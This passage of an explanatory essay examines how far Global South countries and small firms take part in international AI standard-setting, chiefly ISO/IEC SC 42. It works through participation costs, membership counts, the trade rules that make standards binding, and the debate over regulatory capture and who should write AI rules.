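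If the Nairobi firm let one employee spend nine hours a week on SC 42, the time would cost €3,600 a year, at €8 an hour for 50 weeks. Two trips a year at an assumed €2,500 each would bring the total to €8,600, or €34,400 over the four years that ISO/IEC 42001 took. That is several times the $7,200 assumed earlier for a first certification audit. A company with hundreds of products has much more to gain from favourable wording in a standard, while a small firm has little reason to volunteer because its rivals would get the improved standard for free.

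*The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), an interview published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists some of the help available. ISO pays for delegates from eligible developing countries to attend some meetings, and "twinning" programmes pair their standards bodies with richer ones. If a sponsor paid for both trips, the Nairobi firm would still have to pay for the €3,600 of staff time.

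### How many members come from the Global South?

SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, according to ISO. By September 2025, it had 49 participating and 26 observing members. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) puts developing countries at 33% of the total, which would be about 25 of the 75 members.

A list of participating members from about 2024, when the committee was smaller, has 41 countries on it. By World Bank income group, they divide as follows:

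- High income: 28
- Upper-middle income: six (Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Turkey)
- Lower-middle income: four (Egypt, India, the Philippines and Zimbabwe)
- Low income: three (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda)

The Global South's share depends on the definition. Thirteen of the 41 (32%) were below high income. The UN's trade statisticians also class Singapore and Saudi Arabia as developing economies, which raises the count to 15 (37%). For its count of audits, Eticas used a list of regions that includes Singapore but leaves out China, Turkey, the Gulf and Central Asia. Ten of the 41 (24%) would qualify under that list.

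If only those 41 countries had voted, 11 of them could have blocked a standard under the 75% rule. The 13 countries below high income had enough votes to do this, but at least 11 of them would have had to agree, and the group includes countries as different as China and Zimbabwe.

Any claim about the Global South's influence depends most on whether it includes China. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China has dramatically increased its participation and leadership in ISO and IEC. According to the headline of a 2026 南方网 article, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域*, China has led the development of 78 international AI standards. Someone who includes China can say that the Global South already writes a good share of the rules, but that does not help a firm in Nairobi or Dhaka.

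Poorer countries are less well represented on the parent committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating members for the committee's May 2026 meeting in São Paulo. Five were from countries below high income (Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa), and none was from a low-income country.

### How a voluntary standard becomes a condition of trade

A standard becomes compulsory when a law refers to it. Trade rules encourage governments to write such laws. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members should base their regulations on international standards where these exist. A government can depart from them for reasons such as health, security or geography, but it may then have to defend the difference to its trading partners. A ministry with few AI specialists would therefore spend less and face less risk of a trade dispute by adopting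 SC 42's text than by writing its own.

In the EU, a provider that follows an approved European standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching requirement of the AI Act. A provider that uses another method has to show that it works. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that more than 300 experts from over 20 countries are writing these standards in a European committee called JTC 21.

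Kenya has no vote in JTC 21, whose standards will determine what the Nairobi firm has to do before it can sell to a Spanish bank. But Kenya can influence those standards indirectly through SC 42, because the two committees work together on many projects. A sentence that a Kenyan expert gets into an ISO/IEC draft could end up in a European standard.

Customers can make a standard compulsory without any law. The Spanish bank, for example, could refuse to buy from anyone without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

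Firms also have to buy most of the standards, since ISO covers part of its costs by selling them. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. A firm that also wanted the standards on risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias would pay about 1,000 francs, which is small compared with the cost of an audit. The price is a bigger obstacle for people who only want to look something up, such as a lawyer for someone refused a loan or a student thinking of becoming an auditor. In 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology free, which would help with definitions but not with the requirements.

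### Seats outside ISO

In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the first two AI summits. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, says that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none.

The number 118 is the more informative of the two. Only members of the G7 (a group of seven rich countries) could have been in all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by G7 ministers. The survey also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, all of which had far wider support.

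Counting signatures can also overstate influence. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the G7 and OECD opened their AI commitments to countries outside the two groups. Laos and Vietnam, for example, support the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. A survey like the UN's would count both countries as participants, even though the G7 had written the text before they joined.

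Since then, several new forums have brought in more countries:

- India hosted the AI summit in February 2026. The earlier ones were in Britain, South Korea and France.
- The UN's scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts, began a three-year term on February 12, 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. It assesses evidence about AI's effects and can't set rules.
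- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state, first met on July 6 and 7, 2026, as Karim (2026), in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, reports.
- China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, with 29 countries as signatories.

The network of AI safety institutes is smaller and more technical. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The UK coordinates the network. Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income economy, and India, Brazil and China are not on the list.

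The network may come to matter more to AI developers than the larger meetings. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), one researcher argues that the institutes' expertise would let them write standards faster than SC 42, even if people saw them as less legitimate. An ISO standard can require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, but someone still has to write the test, and the institutes are well placed to write it.

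### Absence, influence and the agenda

People who object to how countries make these rules often run together complaints that need different remedies.

Some countries are absent, and money, online access and better-located venues would help them take part. Of SC 42's nine in-person or hybrid plenaries up to 2025, two were in developing countries (in Beijing and Delhi), and none was in Africa or Latin America. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asks for the UN's AI meetings to be held in places that African participants can reach.

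A country can also attend and have little effect. Of SC 42's 19 leading posts in 2025, the United States and Ireland held four each, Japan three and Britain two. China and South Africa held one each, as did Italy, France, Switzerland and Australia. The people in these posts run the meetings and manage the drafts, which gives them a good deal of influence over what gets discussed.

ISO also lists 26 outside organisations that can contribute to SC 42's work in general but cannot vote. They include the European Commission and the European Trade Union Confederation, but not the African Union or ASEAN.

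Keeping experts involved is hard even for a large country. Of the first four people in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, two had offered to work on the standard for AI impact assessments and then stopped responding. One of them had left the organisation he represented. India may therefore have had only two active experts in that group, although four were listed.

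In a few cases, people from the Global South have helped draft the standards. When SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects in October 2020, an Indian editor was responsible for the standard on managing big-data analysis, published in 2022, and a Chinese editor for another project. The editors of the other nine came from Britain, Germany, France and Japan. A South African now jointly leads the group on language processing, where knowledge of African languages could make a real difference to the tests.

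These roles gave their holders access to the text, but that doesn't show that anyone changed it in a way that helped poorer countries. Outsiders can't easily check, because SC 42's working documents require a user account. If ISO published the comments on each draft and the experts' replies, anyone could see whose proposals succeeded. The clearest case of influence comes from the institutes' network, which ran tests in ten languages in 2025 with Kenya taking part and concluded that automatic translation wasn't good enough. That finding affects how the members should test models, though it isn't a standard.

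Critics of the agenda say international bodies worry about future catastrophes while people in poorer countries face harm now. The Global Center on AI Governance names deepfakes in elections, misinformation and AI-assisted violence against women as priorities for Africa. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance call for a Global South-led approach to AI based on development and human rights.

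This criticism applies much more to the institutes' network and the big developers' safety frameworks than to SC 42. The committee has published standards on bias, data quality, explanations and environmental effects, and none of its recent publications is about weapons or loss of control. Its new joint group on AI in finance could directly affect the Nairobi firm's credit tool. The problem with that group is who does the work, since an Irish and an American expert lead it.

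Governments in the Global South haven't dismissed catastrophic risk either. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A pandemic that began with a misused model would probably do most harm where hospitals are weakest, so poorer countries have good reason to want both subjects covered.

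### Do large companies want costly standards?

According to the regulatory capture argument, big companies support expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. Such rules can increase a big company's profits even after it pays to comply. Suppose a standard costs a company with $10 billion in revenue $5 million a year. If the standard stops smaller rivals from taking 0.5% of the company's sales, it protects $50 million in revenue. At a profit margin of 20%, that is worth $10 million, twice what the standard costs.

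Large companies' lobbying against safety rules is the usual reply to the claim that they use such rules to block competition, but the example of California's SB 53 doesn't support that reply. Legislators dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine to satisfy the bill's opponents. However, its main duties never applied to small developers, so they couldn't have kept rivals out. A company would have opposed those duties whether it wanted to block competition or only to save money.

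Rules that cover firms of every size, such as the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, are a fairer test of the capture argument. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, campaigned to lighten those requirements and used the costs of a 50-person firm as its main example. Anthropic welcomed California's exemption for smaller companies. If large companies wanted to burden their rivals, they should have defended the EU requirements and opposed the California exemption. Developers have also mostly weakened their own safety frameworks when revising them, so they seem to have little interest in costly commitments.

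A milder version of the argument, that standards can shut out small firms without anyone intending it, is harder to dismiss. Companies can oppose a law and then help to write the standard that goes with it. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members of the American group that contributes to SC 42. Their staff will naturally recommend procedures their employers already follow. If those procedures become requirements, complying costs these companies almost nothing but might cost a newcomer tens of thousands of euros.

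SC 42 could guard against this by estimating, before the national bodies vote on a draft, what each requirement would cost a twelve-person firm. Small Business Standards, a European association, already takes part as an outside organisation, but ISO's list of these organisations includes no small-business group from a developing country.

### Who should write the rules?

Supporters of a single global minimum standard want a firm to prove its safety once and sell everywhere. A universal standard would also leave companies no unregulated country to move to. Delegates at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 warned that fragmented rules could isolate emerging markets (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Turkey's president wants a UN convention on AI.

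Agreement among nearly 200 governments is slow and may cover very little. In food safety, for example, countries have set limits for 1,144 pesticides on rice, but the international food standards body has approved limits for only 66 of them. For the rest, exporters still have to check the rules in each market.

The World Bank's *International standards proliferate reshaping global economy* (2025) proposes an "adapt-align-author" approach, which would let poorer countries start by adapting international standards to local conditions, then align with them and help write them as they develop. Adapting made sense for the Indian bias test, which needed questions about caste that the American original lacked. The drawback is that a country that waits to help write standards may find the important ones already settled. Schoemaker's *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*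 (2026) argues that standards carry the assumptions of whoever writes them, that others pay to adapt, and that early advantages grow.

Countries in a regional bloc could share the cost of taking part. The intergovernmental South Centre's *Statement on AI for Africa Initiative* (2025) recommends common standards, and that African countries align their national strategies with the African Union's frameworks and the continent's free-trade agreement. If ten countries split the €8,600 a year that a seat would cost the Nairobi firm, each would pay €860. They would have to agree on what their expert should ask for, and the larger economies might usually get their way. Each country would also need to keep its own membership of SC 42, since a bloc has no vote there.

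Others would leave the rules for the most capable models to the few governments and companies that build them, because they know the technology and a small group can act quickly. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes the same choice for summits, where inviting everyone makes decisions more legitimate but concrete results less likely. But people all over the world would suffer from a bad decision, and the companies would be helping to regulate themselves.

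These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each suits a different kind of rule. A test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen should give the same result in Nairobi and in London, so a small expert group could write it and publish the method, without the dangerous details, for others to challenge. A test for bias in lending needs input from people who know the borrowers. A global committee would be well suited to writing a shared format for audit reports, which would help everyone.

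Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes a similar case for many overlapping centres of governance, so that a failure in one doesn't stop the others. A rich country can send people to all of these centres. Kenya would pay €43,000 a year to follow five forums with one part-time expert each, at €8,600 per seat.
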